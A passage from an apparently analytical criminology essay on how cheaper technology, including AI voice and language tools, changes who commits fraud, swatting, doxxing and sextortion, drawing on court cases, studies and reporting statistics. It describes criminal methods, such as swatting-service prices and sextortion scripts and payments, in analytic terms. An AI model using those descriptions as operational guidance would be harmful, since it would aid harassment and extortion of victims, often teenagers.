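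The best-known evidence for the theory comes from Peterborough in England. *Young people's differential vulnerability to criminogenic exposure* (Wikström, Mann and Hardie, 2018) used a study that had followed 716 randomly chosen children from the age of 12. Interviewers recorded hour by hour where the teenagers were, who they were with, what they were doing and whether they committed a crime. The researchers linked these records to a survey of each small area of the city. The teenagers' own morals and self-control accounted for most of the power to predict offending. The prediction improved substantially when the researchers added the setting, such as being out unsupervised with friends in a commercial centre or a neighbourhood where residents seldom stepped in. The setting also made much more difference to crime-prone teenagers than to others. The researchers calculated that making teenagers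 less crime-prone would reduce their offending much more than keeping them out of bad settings.

That counts against the idea that a cheap tool can turn almost anyone into an offender. But the study measured exposure by where teenagers were and who they were with, and people carry a phone app everywhere. If nearly every teenager is exposed, the difference between those who offend and those who don't would depend almost entirely on their morals and self-control. The teenagers also reported both their own attitudes and their own crimes, which may make the link look stronger than it is. And the moral filter may be weaker for an act this new. Most people learn early that stealing is wrong, but a fourteen-year-old may never have heard anyone say what is wrong with a fake picture.

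*An experimental test of Situational Action Theory of crime causation* tested the filter more directly, in a German experiment with 3,088 people. Participants read a scenario about selling prescription drugs illegally, in which the social norms, the sanctions, the risk of detection and the possible gain varied. The study analysed separately whether people saw the crime as an option and how willing they were to commit it. Personal morality did filter whether they saw it as an option. Deterrence, high self-control and hearing that others disapproved all lowered willingness. What people say about an imaginary sale may differ from what they do. *Peeking into the Black Box of Offender Decision-Making* adds that most tests of the theory neither capture who offends in what setting at a given moment nor show how the person decided.

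A survey could help distinguish the three accounts by asking people who had made a fake about their other misconduct, their impulsiveness and whether they thought making fakes was wrong. If many of them had otherwise clean records, that would support Clarke's account over Gottfredson and Hirschi's. Wikström's theory could also explain clean records if the makers saw little wrong with making fakes. The answers would need careful interpretation, because people who have already made a fake have a reason to decide that it was harmless.

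Wikström's theory also has an implication for deterrence. The Centre for Analytic Criminology holds that threats and checks affect only people who are deliberating, and that people deliberate most in unfamiliar circumstances and act out of habit in familiar ones. An on-screen warning should therefore have more effect on someone making a first fake than on an experienced fraudster making a routine call.

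### Saturation

In the model so far, each person's gain doesn't depend on how many others are doing the same thing. That is roughly true for people acting on a grudge, but fraudsters compete for the same savings. Saturation is the point at which so many offenders target the same pool of victims that another would do no better there than elsewhere.

Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, applied the economics of fishing grounds to phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up their passwords. No phisher can keep others away from the victims, money that one phisher takes is not there for the next, and a person who has lost money once becomes more careful with the rest. Total takings rise with total effort up to a point and then fall. Phishers still have a reason to continue, and others to join, as long as an hour of phishing pays better than an hour of whatever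 else they could do. New phishers stop joining when average takings per hour equal the cost of an hour, including the earnings they give up elsewhere.

In an invented example, fraudsters together put in E thousand hours a year, and each hour brings in 100 − E dollars on average. If an hour costs them $40, they will keep joining until they reach 60,000 hours and take $2.4 million. If the cost falls to $20, they will reach 80,000 hours but take only $1.6 million, because the added hours lower the average return. Herley and Florêncio reach the same conclusion about phishing: the easier it gets, the less phishers take in total. The first people to use a better tool make good money, but only until others catch up. A rise in phishing emails may therefore be a sign that phishers are doing badly.

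The conclusion depends on how high the cost is to begin with. In the same example, if the cost of an hour falls from $80 to $40, takings rise from $1.6 million to $2.4 million. Herley and Florêncio argued that phishing was well past its peak, partly because a survey suggested that two-thirds of people had already received phishing emails. Fraud that needs weeks of conversation with each victim has been much more expensive than sending emails, so cheaper labour could increase the total stolen for some time before crowding reduces it.

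Herley and Florêncio estimated annual American phishing losses at about $61 million, a fiftieth of a widely quoted figure. Divided among the 113,000 participants other researchers had counted in one underground market, that is a few hundred dollars each. They warned that their estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. They multiplied the number of victims by the median loss, $200, because a few exaggerated claims can inflate an average. Using the median was reasonable with survey data, but it leaves out the rare, enormous losses that gangs impersonating company executives seek.

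Herley and Florêncio argued that people kept phishing despite the poor pay because stories of easy money kept attracting newcomers, who replaced those giving up. They suggested that experienced phishers may have earned more by selling tools and services to beginners than by phishing. Saturation may therefore mean that many people enter, earn very little and leave, in which case a forum full of beginners would be poor evidence that beginners are succeeding.

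Herley's later paper considers the same problem for a single attacker choosing whom to approach. Attacking everyone is profitable only if the share of people who will fall for it exceeds the cost of an attempt divided by the sum of that cost and the gain from a success. If 1% of people are potential victims, the gain must be at least 99 times the cost. When potential victims are scarcer, the attacker has to be more selective and misses many of those who remain. In one of Herley's examples, a tenfold fall in the share of potential victims cuts the number the attacker can profitably defraud by a factor of 24. Rival attackers can cause such a fall, so when many fraudsters arrive, each earns less than he would if they merely divided the victims among themselves.

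Herley gave the same explanation for why so many scam emails mention Nigeria, even though the scam is well known. An absurd story puts off sceptics who would waste the scammer's time, so only the most trusting people reply. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. The crude emails might come from beginners who cannot afford anything better and mostly fail. Both explanations are plausible, but they imply opposite kinds of sender, so the content of a scam is weak evidence of who is behind it.

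AI changes the costs in these calculations. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a pet's name, which may occasionally open somebody's bank account. Finding the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than they are worth, but a language model that reads social media makes it cheaper to collect such details. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argued that scams had been limited by the labour of persuading people who replied. With a language model, they wrote, one scammer could run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once, and a subtler story would also catch people who would never have believed in a Nigerian prince. Running more conversations is an intensity effect, and a large one could keep newcomers out, because they would be competing with people who run thousands. Subtler stories enlarge the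 pool of victims, which delays saturation. On the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, some romance scammers already complain of losing victims to chatbots.

With crowding added to the earlier model, a cheaper fake can reduce the number of people who commit fraud. If collecting still costs $600 and competition halves the net value of a fraud to everyone who wants money, 350 people offend for money at C = $50, compared with 500 when the fake cost $400. If each commits 100 acts instead of 10, their acts still rise sevenfold, from 5,000 to 35,000.

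No similar limit applies to impersonation motivated by a grudge. A man who humiliates his former wife with a fake gets no less satisfaction because a stranger in another city does the same to his own former wife. His satisfaction could shrink if fakes became so common that people paid little attention to them. Among teenagers, each new offender may make the next one more likely, because a boy whose friends have all made such pictures is more likely to see it as an option and less likely to expect their disapproval.

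## Swatting and doxxing: few providers, many customers

In the model above, anyone who wants to impersonate somebody has to do it himself. In swatting, which is making a false emergency report to bring armed police to a target, one person often has the grudge and another makes the call. Doxxing, which is publishing someone's private identifying information without consent, usually to expose them to harassment, can supply the address. Technology made swatting easier well before generative AI, so its history shows how the mix of offenders changed as a result.

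### Party lines and false caller ID

One of the first swatting rings to reach an American court formed on telephone party lines, chat services on which many callers could talk at once. From 2002 to 2006 its members made false reports to police in more than 60 cities, according to Trahan's *5 plead guilty to pranks that lured SWAT teams* (2007), a Dallas newspaper report. One defendant's lawyer said that people who crossed someone on the lines could have tow trucks or twenty unwanted pizzas sent to their houses.

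In June 2006 Guadalupe Santana Martinez rang the police in Alvarado, Texas, claimed to be a member of a local family, and said he had shot some of them and was holding the rest hostage. According to the Department of Justice's *Ringleaders in "Swatting/Spoofing" Conspiracy Sentenced* (2008), he used an internet phone and a commercial card that falsified the caller's number, so the call seemed to come from the family's house. Armed officers surrounded the house, where a 60-year-old lorry driver lived whose daughter had fallen out with some members of the swatting ring.

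Martinez made the call, but other members had agreed on the target. Jason Trowbridge, a debt collector, looked people up in credit databases he could access through his work. Chad Ward, who owned a chat-line business and a tattoo parlour, paid to have certain people targeted, according to the FBI. So swatting had a paying customer before anyone openly advertised it. Martinez received 30 months in prison, while Ward, Trowbridge and Stuart Rosoff, whom prosecutors called the leader, received 60 months each.

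An FBI agent told Trahan that the ring made swatting calls for "bragging rights and ego", and in UPI's *Fake 911 calls are latest cybercrime* (2008) another agent said that swatting had no profit motive. Nobody in the ring seems to have made a living from the calls, which is consistent with what the agents said, but their explanation leaves out the man who paid for some of the calls.

The ring's members had skills such as posing as telephone company staff to get information or cut off somebody's line. The FBI's *Don't Make the Call* (2008) described swatting as a new twist on phone phreaking, the 1970s pastime of exploiting the telephone network. But anybody could legally buy a card that falsified the caller's number. eSchool News (2009) reported that dispatchers could not tell which calls came over the internet, and quoted one person who hoped swatting would not become "a widespread hobby".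 According to TribLive's *California man sentenced to 20 years in fatal swatting*, the FBI had already noted in 2008 that swatting was commonplace among gamers.

### The quarrel in Wichita

In December 2017 two young men argued over a $1.50 bet on the online game *Call of Duty*. Krebs on Security (2019), a security news site, reports that Casey Viner, in Ohio, wanted revenge on Shane Gaskill, in Kansas, and turned to Tyler Barriss, a Californian who had bragged of swatting hundreds of schools. Barriss told the Wichita police that he had shot his father and was holding his family hostage. He gave them an old address that Gaskill had supplied. Andrew Finch, who lived there and had no part in the argument, stepped onto his porch, and an officer shot and killed him.

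Viner had a grudge against Gaskill and asked Barriss to make the call. Barriss had no quarrel with Gaskill, but he had the experience and nerve to do it. He pleaded guilty to more than 50 felonies across the country, according to the Department of Justice, and received 20 years in prison. Viner received 15 months. Gaskill, the intended victim, received 18 months after violating his probation, the Associated Press reported. A count of swatters based on who made the calls would include Barriss once, for all his incidents, and leave out Viner.

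### Swatting at a listed price

Viner had to know a swatter, but by 2023 a stranger could order a call from Torswats, an account on the messaging app Telegram. Vice found that the account charged $75 to close a school and $50 for a call meant to make police handcuff someone and search the house, with discounts for returning customers. Both prices were below the average of $87.50 that sellers on MrDeepFakes asked for a fake sexual video.

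In 33 of the 35 recordings that Torswats posted, the caller seemed to use a synthetic voice and could change its words quickly enough to answer the operator's questions. Malwarebytes' *Swatting-as-a-Service is a growing and complicated problem to solve* (2023), a security company's blog post, called the voices AI-generated. Vice said more cautiously that they might have come from other speech software. It suggested that the voices let Torswats make many calls with little effort while hiding the caller's own voice.

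The person behind the account was Alan Filion, a Californian teenager who made more than 375 swatting and threat calls between August 2022 and January 2024. In the Department of Justice's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree*, prosecutors say he did it for "both profit and recreation". He wrote in January 2023 that he had first swatted someone two or three years earlier and had turned it into a business in the previous six to nine months. If that is true, he started at about 13 or 14 and began selling swattings at 15.

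The order of events suggests that synthetic speech did not make Torswats a swatter. In spring 2023 he posted what he called one of his first calls "with my own voice in a long time", which implies that he had used his real voice in earlier calls. The software probably had an intensity effect, letting an existing offender do more. A customer is a better candidate for an entry effect. Police in Dubuque, Iowa, charged a 16-year-old boy with ordering Torswats' threats against a local high school. If the charge was right, the boy could close a school without speaking to a dispatcher. It is unknown whether he would have made the call himself if nobody had been selling one.

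Filion also made calls that had nothing to do with customers. Thomasz Szabo, a Romanian, set up chat servers for internet trolling in 2018 and moved on to swatting by late 2020, according to Kunzelman's *Romanian man sentenced to prison for swatting spree* (2026). In December 2023 he told a Serbian associate, Nemanja Radovanovic, that they should choose American politicians from both parties because "we are not on any side". A day later, prosecutors say, Radovanovic and Filion began a spree against at least 25 members of Congress or their relatives. Prosecutors attributed Szabo's interest to the "entertainment value" of watching police respond. The list of targets alone would reasonably have suggested political intimidation.

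Other swatters have political motives. The Department of Justice's *Former Atomwaffen Division Leader Sentenced for Swatting Conspiracy* describes a ring that targeted journalists, a historic African American church and an Islamic centre, among others. One member, a former leader of a violent racist group, received a 41-month prison sentence. He chose at least two of the targets, a news organisation and an investigative journalist, according to Connection Newspapers' *Guilty Plea for Swatting Conspiracy*.

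Filion's motives may have gone beyond profit and recreation. Prosecutors listed six online names for him in *United States of America v. Alan W. Filion* (2024), including "Third Reich of Kiwiswats". *WIRED*'s *YouTube, Discord, and Lord of the Rings Led Police to a Teen* reports that accounts the FBI linked to the case had been used to search for the number of Jews in the United States, as well as for speech software to use on phone calls. The name and the search about Jews could reflect conviction or a taste for shocking people, and the calls are not enough to tell which.

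### The campus hoaxes

In August 2025, as American students returned to university, callers falsely reported gunmen on a series of campuses. The Center for Internet Security's *Information Sharing Following College Active Shooter Reports* attributes calls targeting at least ten universities in five days to a group called Purgatory. The callers reused a script, often saying the gunman was in the library. GPAHE, an organisation that monitors extremism, traced many of the calls to one member, known as "Gores".

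Gores told *WIRED* that the group would threaten a school for $20, according to Fox 29's *Online group responsible for hoax active shooter calls at US universities*. The price then rose to $95 as the news spread. He also said the group had earned about $100,000 since the spree began little more than a week earlier. That would take over 1,000 orders at $95, or 5,000 at $20. The claim is hard to believe unless the money came from something else, and sellers have reason to exaggerate demand.

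Customers may not have ordered the campus calls. In April 2026 federal prosecutors charged a juvenile who had picked the institutions at random and had no connection with any of them, according to the Department of Justice's *Charges Announced Against Member of Online Cybercriminal Group "Purgatory"*. The rise in price suggests that the calls worked as advertising, whatever the caller intended.

Brayden Grace, who helped create an earlier group with the same name, admitted swatting and doxxing to strike at rivals, gain notoriety, try to make money and have fun, according to the Department of Justice's *Ohio Man Pleads Guilty to Federal Swatting Charges*. The FBI (2025) found a similar mix of motives in the Com, a loose international network, many of whose members are minors. Some of its groups sell swatting, members gain standing from calls that attract attention, and leaders have used swatting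 to punish people who disobey them. The Department of Justice's *Bremerton Washington, man sentenced to 3 years in prison* describes a case involving extortion, in which a 21-year-old received three years for calls in the United States and Canada.

### Who calls and who orders

Instigators do not always pay the callers. Strauss, another member of the first Purgatory group, encouraged a co-conspirator to "shut down" an airport, and the co-conspirator phoned in a threat to Albany's airport, according to Nottingham MD (2025), a local news site. Grace once posted a casino's address and the local police number, and members of the group threatened the casino that day. SC Media's *Man sentenced for role in swatting attacks* (2026) reported that Callum Dare, an administrator of the doxxing site Doxbin, made no calls himself but edited together footage of police responding to hoaxes to inspire more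 of them.

| Case | Who made the calls | Who ordered or urged them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Party lines, 2002–06 | Martinez, who could pose as a desperate relative; status within the ring | Rosoff, Ward and others, with telephone skills or money; quarrels on the lines |
| Wichita, 2017 | Barriss, a practised serial swatter; a taste for bragging | Viner, 18, who needed no skill; a gaming grudge |
| Torswats, 2022–24 | Filion, 16 for most of the calls and already experienced; money and fun | A boy of 16, charged with ordering threats against a local school; motive unreported |
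| Congress, 2023–24 | Filion and allegedly Radovanovic; apparently fun | Szabo, in his mid-twenties, who ran the chat servers; entertainment |
| Campuses, 2025 | A juvenile, according to the charges; targets picked at random | Possibly nobody |

Age does not distinguish callers from their customers. According to Police Magazine (2025), Filion was 16 when he made most of his calls, the same age as the boy in Iowa. Callers and customers differ more in their experience and their relationship to the target. Viner knew the man he wanted to hurt, and the Iowa boy allegedly chose a school in his own town, while Barriss and Filion mostly had no connection to their targets.

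A cheaper technique can therefore bring in new people who commission harm, while a few experienced people make a growing share of the calls. Suppose 125 of a caller's 375 calls were ordered by 125 different people. One person made the calls but 126 share responsibility for them, so neither the number of incidents nor the number of callers is a good guide to how many people have offended. Arresting the caller would still leave 125 customers who might look for another one.

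Court records establish that a few people made hundreds of swatting calls. But prosecutors have named so few buyers that the existence of many customers is mostly inferred from advertisements, discounts and sellers' boasts.

Denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target's internet connection until it stops working, offer better support. Collier and Hutchings, in *Cybercrime*, describe how "booter" services began renting out these attacks from about $5 a month and advertising to gamers. A small number of prominent attacks grew to at least tens of thousands a day, mostly against home connections and presumably often to win a game. Beginners once hoped to learn the skills themselves, but now they form what Collier and Hutchings call "a consumer class", buying from the few people who run the services. However, a booter can automate each attack, while somebody still has to conduct a swatting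 call, which probably kept the number of Filion's customers far below a booter's.

### What the counts measure

No American agency officially tracked swatting until the FBI opened a database in May 2023. Fox News cites an estimate by Kevin Kolbye, the FBI agent quoted earlier on the Dallas case, that incidents rose from 400 in 2011 to more than 1,000 in 2019. Filion averaged about 265 calls a year, so four people calling at his rate would account for roughly all of Kolbye's 2019 figure. The estimate is rough, but it shows that a few callers could easily produce a national rise.

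ABC News' *FBI creates a national database to track swatting* reported 129 incidents in the FBI's swatting database, and The Week's *Hoax callers menace thousands of people a year* later reported more than 550. Police forces contribute to the database voluntarily, according to an FBI (2023) flyer, so part of any rise may reflect more forces taking part. The Week also cites a separate count of more than 770 incidents at schools alone in 2023, which suggests that the database missed many. The FBI declined to publish a total for 2024, according to The Center Square's *FBI Won't Provide Number of Swatting Call Incidents for 2024* (2025).

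In August 2026 the FBI warned that swatters were shifting from private individuals they disliked to schools, hospitals and other public buildings. It described recent incidents as part of a larger coordinated effort and listed signs of a hoax, including callers who mispronounce local names or seem to be reading from a script. Those signs fit a few people calling places all over the country. The shift in targets may be larger in police records than in reality, because a hoax at a hospital attracts more notice than one at a house, and it does not show that people have stopped swatting their enemies.

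### Doxxing

Doxxing requires only information and a place to publish it, not a phone call or a performance. Snyder, Doerfler and colleagues (2017) published the first quantitative study of it, *Fifteen Minutes of Unwanted Fame*. They built software to recognise dox files, the documents listing a victim's details, and ran it on 1.7 million text files. Most of these came from three public websites, according to Technical.ly.

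Revenge and "justice" were the leading motives for doxxing, while competition and politics each accounted for just over 1% of the motives the researchers could discern, according to NYU Tandon's *Why They Dox*. NYU's *A Quantitative Analysis of Doxing* reports that the largest group of victims was American men in their early twenties who played video games. Competition's small share is a little surprising given how many victims were gamers, but a player who doxxes an opponent after losing may well describe the motive as revenge.

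The researchers had to work from what the files contained, and people who publish a stranger's address have reason to present it as punishment. "Justice" is better read as the doxxers' excuse than as a finding about their victims. In Cornish and Clarke's terms, it suggests offenders who feel provoked, or mundane offenders who need to think well of themselves. The study also covered only public websites, so it would not include a doxxer who sent an address to one angry former husband or to a private group.

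The 1% figure for politics may no longer hold. In June 2026 a man in Santa Monica pleaded guilty to doxxing a lawyer for the US immigration enforcement agency and urging others to swat her, according to McClallen's *Santa Monica Man Pleads Guilty to Doxxing ICE Attorney* (2026). His case, like Grace's post about the casino, shows how a doxxer can solicit an offence without paying anyone or knowing who will act. But a prosecution involving a federal lawyer is much more likely to make the news than a dispute between gamers, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2017 study on a comparable sample.

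Finding a target's information used to depend on access as much as skill. The party-line ring had a debt collector with access, and Collier and Hutchings note that British prosecutors have brought cases against many police officers and staff for misusing police databases. A language model could help someone with a grudge and no contacts by searching public posts, but it would not replace insider access. AI has also changed how doxxers deliver the information. In early 2023, according to Vice, somebody harassed a series of voice actors by having an AI program read out their home addresses. The program made the harassment more menacing, but the harm still came from addresses the harasser had already found.

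### Which offenders get caught

People who swat often, and boast about it, are much easier to catch than people who do it once. If each call carried an independent 1% chance of leading to an arrest, someone who made 375 calls would have a 98% chance of being caught. Court records would then greatly exaggerate the share of prolific callers. Filion, Szabo and Purgatory all ran channels or servers that investigators could study, whereas a caller who rings once about a neighbour and tells nobody leaves much less evidence. KGUN 9's *Cochise County teen in custody, suspected of swatting calls in Louisiana* (2026) links one suspect, an Arizona teenager arrested in September 2026, to only two calls, in Louisiana. No one knows how many others like him escape arrest.

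Collier and Hutchings write that police seldom investigate minor cybercrime because there are so many cases and each is worth little. Swatting is more serious, but victims can still struggle to interest law enforcement. Lopp tried to have the person behind his swatting prosecuted, and he had a witness. He writes that a state investigator did not return his message and that an FBI tip line had an indefinite wait.

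Customers are probably even harder to find than providers, because they often pay in cryptocurrency and the voice on the recorded call isn't theirs. The few customers police identify may be the ones with an obvious connection to the target, such as a pupil at the school, which would make customers in general look more personally motivated than they are.

Official secrecy and delay also obscure who the offenders are. American law bars prosecutors from publishing most details of juvenile cases, so the background of the teenager charged over the campus hoaxes may never become public. Dare was 26 when a court sentenced him in 2026, but the FBI had alerted the Welsh police to him in 2019, when he was about 19. News reports that give an offender's age at sentencing can make offenders seem several years older than they were when they committed their crimes.

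### How little these offences depend on a convincing fake

Doxxing usually involves no impersonation, because it harms people by revealing true information about them. Swatting involves a lie, sometimes about the caller's identity. Martinez posed as a member of the family he was targeting, and Filion once gave a senior federal law enforcement officer's name as his own and claimed to have killed the officer's mother. But the dispatchers had never heard the people being impersonated speak, so a voice clone would have added nothing. Most of Torswats' synthetic voices seem not to have imitated any particular person, so those calls fall outside AI impersonation as defined here.

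The synthetic voices did not have to be good either. The FBI lists an oddly calm caller as a warning sign of swatting, but police cannot safely ignore a report of a gunman just because the caller sounds wooden. Synthetic speech is useful to a swatter because it hides his identity, whereas a fraudster pretending to be somebody's son needs it to sound like the son.

The split between customer and caller may not carry over to sexual deepfakes either. People who ordered swattings, like the buyers on MrDeepFakes, probably lacked the nerve or knowledge to do the work themselves. But an app that makes the picture removes the need for a seller, so the few prolific makers no longer dominate the trade.

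## Sextortion: from personal coercion to organised extortion

In sextortion, an offender threatens to release sexual images of a person to obtain money, more images or compliance. In the mid-2010s, the typical offender against a teenager was someone she knew, often a current or former boyfriend. In most of the recent reports, the offender is a stranger overseas who wants money from a boy. Cheaper techniques seem to have brought in more businesslike offenders, and most of this happened before AI could have contributed much.

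### Partners, acquaintances and strangers

For *Sextortion of Minors*, Wolak, Finkelhor and colleagues (2018) surveyed 1,385 Americans aged 18 to 25, recruited mainly through Facebook advertisements in 2015. Of these, 572 had been minors when the threats began, and 91% of those were female. Among the minors, 59% knew the offender in person. Most of the offenders they knew were current or former partners, and about half were under 18.

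Two-thirds of the minors said the offender had demanded more sexual images, and 42% said he wanted them to stay in or return to a relationship. Only 4% reported a demand for money, compared with 12% of those who were adults at the time. More than a quarter of the minors were threatened for over six months. These offenders mostly wanted sex or control, and they had little trouble getting images to threaten the minors with, since three-quarters of the minors had knowingly given them a picture.

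People who answer an advertisement about sextortion are not a random sample, and only 2,337 of the 8,183 who started the survey finished it. A boy who had blocked a stranger after one demand for cash might not have taken part. But the researchers defined sextortion broadly, as any threat to show a sexual image, real or fake, to make the victim do something. An earlier report on the same project, *Sextortion* (Wolak and Finkelhor, 2016), described two main groups of offenders: aggrieved partners, and people who met the victim online and demanded more images or sexual interactions.

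The criminologists Roberta Liggett O'Malley and Karen Holt sorted 152 offenders into four types, according to MSUToday (2020), their university's news service. Minor-focused offenders pursued victims under 18, cybercrime offenders used computer-based tactics such as hacking, intimately violent offenders threatened current or former partners, and transnational offenders targeted strangers purely for money. The cases came from media reports and court documents, which favour unusual or serious crimes, so the study can't show how common each type was. It does establish that some offenders were extorting strangers purely for money before 2021. *Online sextortion*, a study of a decade of community reports, points out that early researchers concentrated on sexual motives, so they may have missed some of these offenders.

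### The turn to money

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the American clearinghouse to which technology companies must report child sexual abuse material. In its sextortion reports from 2013 to 2016, 78% of the victims were girls and 7% of the offenders demanded money. Researchers at Thorn, a child-protection charity, worked with NCMEC on *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024) to see what had changed. They took all the reports, more than 15 million, from four two-week periods in each year from 2020 to 2023. They used software to find likely sextortion cases and checked those by hand.

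Researchers found a large wave of cases beginning in early 2022. In the year to August 2023, NCMEC received an average of 812 sextortion reports a week, and the researchers classed 556 of those weekly reports as financial. Of the victims whose age and sex were reported, 90% were boys aged 14 to 17. Typically, someone posed as a girl of about the same age, persuaded the boy to send a picture and then threatened to show it to his family and friends.

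Only 348 of the 556 reports contained an explicit demand for money. The researchers counted the other 208 because they were linked to Nigeria or Côte d'Ivoire, the two countries most associated with the crime. That is a sensible guess, since the threats were often identical, but it partly assumes that the motive was money, which a study of motives would need to establish.

Reports of financial sextortion to NCMEC have kept rising. It received 26,718 in 2023, according to its *Where is Sextortion Happening?* (2024). It received more than 36,000 in 2024 and more than 50,000 in 2025 (NCMEC, 2026). By August 2026 it had already received over 40,000 more, according to the Associated Press story *Takeaways from the AP and FRONTLINE investigation into sextortion* (Daily Sitka Sentinel, 2026).

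The FBI received more than 75,000 sextortion reports in 2025 and referred about 5,700 of them to NCMEC, CyberScoop reported, so most of those victims were presumably adults. In a Canadian study of posts on a victims' forum, which Thorn cites, 98% of the victims were male but only 38% were under 18. In Britain, the Report Remove helpline, where children can report sexual images of themselves, received 394 reports of sextortion in 2025, up 23%. Boys made 98% of those reports, according to The Independent's *Record number of children reporting online sextortion in UK, data reveals* (2026).

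### What became cheaper

A former boyfriend already has his victim's phone number and often her pictures, and he knows who her friends are. A stranger has to find a victim, gain his trust, get a picture, learn who matters to him and collect the payment from another country. Almost everything that has become easier is something only the stranger needs to do, which is probably why the newcomers were after money.

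Social networks made it easy for an offender to contact many teenage strangers at once. They also often display a teenager's friends and relatives, which makes the threat of exposure frightening. In Thorn's sample, Instagram and Snapchat were the most common places for first contact.

Offenders could copy ready-made scripts instead of working out what to say. The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies online threats, found blackmail scripts and instructional videos on three public websites, where they had more than half a million views (Raffile, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2024, *A Digital Pandemic*). The most popular scripts had been public since 2021. Victims in several countries had received messages with the same wording, as had victims in an American prosecution. Thorn's researchers also found identical threats in different reports.

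Instant payment made it easier to collect small sums. Gift cards and one popular payment app each made up about a quarter of the payment methods in Thorn's sample. Victims who paid typically sent $100, although the offender's highest demand was typically $390. A teenager can send $100 without a bank clerk asking questions. It is much harder to collect someone's wired savings, and the scam compounds had staff to launder the money. Sextortionists can still need help collecting payments. The Associated Press found extortionists in Nigeria using accounts held by money mules, people who receive and pass on stolen funds.

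Herley's rule about attackers and potential victims shows why such small sums can be worthwhile. According to Snapchat's internal figures, cited by Raffile and colleagues, about 31% of teenagers who engage with one of these offenders send a compromising picture. If one in ten of those then pays $100, the offender profits as long as each conversation costs him less than about $3.10, including the value of his time. That would be a poor return for someone with a steady job in Ohio. In Nigeria, more than 90% of workers have no stable, formal job, according to the Associated Press, so many more people there would find it worth doing. Cheap communication let people with little to lose in wages extort teenagers in rich countries.

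The scripts best explain the timing. Social networks and payment apps were well established before 2021, so their existence alone can't explain a surge that began in 2022. Raffile and colleagues go further and call the tenfold rise in cases over 18 months "a direct result" of the scripts and videos. Their evidence shows that offenders used the scripts and that commenters were eager to get them. It doesn't rule out the reverse, that the crime was already profitable and its success created the demand for instructions. Views are also a poor measure of the number of offenders, because many viewers may never blackmail anybody.

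### New criminals or old fraudsters

Raffile and colleagues attribute virtually all financial sextortion of minors to the Yahoo Boys, a loose West African network of online fraudsters named after the email service they once used for scams. This claim is probably too strong. Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire accounted for 47% of the reports in Thorn's sample that were linked to a country, and the country recorded was sometimes the victim's rather than the offender's. Offenders in Côte d'Ivoire also seemed to work differently, more often threatening boys with prison or insisting that they stay in constant contact.

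The Yahoo Boys had run romance scams, fake job offers and frauds on the elderly before they took up sextortion, so at least some of the new sextortionists were already criminals. This was not displacement in the usual sense, since nobody seems to have blocked their earlier frauds. Their move would appear as an entry effect in a count of sextortionists, even if the number of online fraudsters had not grown.

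Other recruits do seem to be new to crime. The Associated Press found that many Nigerians regard scamming as temporary work while they finish university or look for legitimate work, and that friends pass scripts to one another. One scammer it photographed in Lagos for *A Canadian teen was blackmailed after sending nude images* (2026) was a student. Nigerian officers arrested 25 people at an apartment in Benin City that they said was a training school for internet fraud, The Nightly reported. A Lagos criminologist told the Associated Press that there was "no shame in being a Yahoo Boy", whereas the head of Nigeria's financial crimes commission has called them a national shame, so the norm is in dispute. But where friends admire scammers, Wikström's theory would predict that more people see blackmail as an option, whatever it costs.

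These offenders are businesslike in their aims and methods, but many may be beginners. Thorn's researchers took the shared wording and reports of offenders reusing the same profile pictures as a sign of organised crime. But strangers who had downloaded the same script would leave much the same evidence. Raffile and colleagues call the Yahoo Boys "distributed", which suggests people practising the same trade more than a gang with a boss.

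Some groups are organised. In November 2023 American prosecutors indicted a Nigerian man and four alleged co-conspirators over a scheme that they say took more than $2.5 million in Bitcoin. At $390 a payment, that would be about 6,400 payments. A few groups of this size could account for much of the national count, in which case much of the rise would be an intensity effect among a few prolific offenders. Arrest data cannot settle the question. Raffile and colleagues knew of only three indictments of such offenders when they wrote. *Constructing Offender Typologies From Judicial Data*, a quantitative typology of sextortion offenders, appeared only in March 2026. It also relies on court records, which will tend to over-represent offenders whom local police can reach.

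### Whether money replaced other motives

Offenders demanded money in 7% of NCMEC's cases between 2013 and 2016, and in up to two-thirds by 2022–23. This doesn't show that offenders stopped wanting sex or control, because the share of those cases can fall while their number stays the same. If sexual cases stayed at 93 a week while money cases rose from 7 to 600, the sexual share would drop from 93% to 13%.

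Organised extortion is more likely to add to personal coercion than to replace it, because the two kinds of offender have so little in common. A man in Lagos who blackmails a boy in Ontario does not remove an Ohio boy's reasons for threatening his former girlfriend. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 80,000 sextortion reports that year. About 50,000 were financial, which leaves up to 30,000 others, though some of those may not state what the offender wanted.

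Other motives may also be growing. NCMEC received more than 3,000 reports in 2025 about violent online groups that push children to harm themselves or others, more than double the number in 2024. It attributes most of the rise to better reporting by companies. Some offenders were already demanding self-harm by the time of the 2015 survey, in which 13% of the minors said the offender had told them to hurt themselves.

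Changes in reporting could, in principle, also explain the whole rise in financial sextortion. NCMEC only began tracking it in 2022, and Thorn warns that its data for 2020 and 2021 may be incomplete and may undercount sextortion for sexual purposes. The 7,200% increase from 2021 to 2022 that Raffile and colleagues quote therefore shows little more than that the rise was large. Most reports in Thorn's sample came from Instagram, so a change in how one company detects the crime could change the total. Several reports can concern the same child. In 2024 the REPORT Act required American companies to report the online enticement of children, a category that includes sextortion. Enticement reports rose by 158% in 2025, and NCMEC says the law affected that figure.

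Some factors lower the number of reports. NCMEC says that the spread of end-to-end encryption, which stops companies from reading messages, contributed to a 19% fall in its reports of all kinds in 2024. Many victims never report, which *Impacts of sexual extortion on minors* (2025), from the Australian Institute of Criminology, attributes to embarrassment, fear of the offender and fear of punishment for having behaved sexually online. Australian authorities estimate that only one victim in ten goes to the police, according to Raffile and colleagues.

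Even so, changes in reporting cannot easily explain the change in who the victims were. Thorn suggests that girls threatened by people they know may go to the local police and never appear in NCMEC's data. That is plausible, but it would have been just as true in 2013, when girls made up 78% of NCMEC's cases. An American law also cannot have raised the number of British children who contacted a helpline themselves, although publicity might have. NCMEC also knows of at least three dozen American teenage boys who have killed themselves after financial sextortion. Such deaths come to light whatever an app's reporting rules are, if somebody finds the messages.

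Financial sextortion has therefore very probably risen, though the size of the rise is uncertain. There is no good evidence that sextortion motivated by sex or control fell.

### Pictures the victim never took

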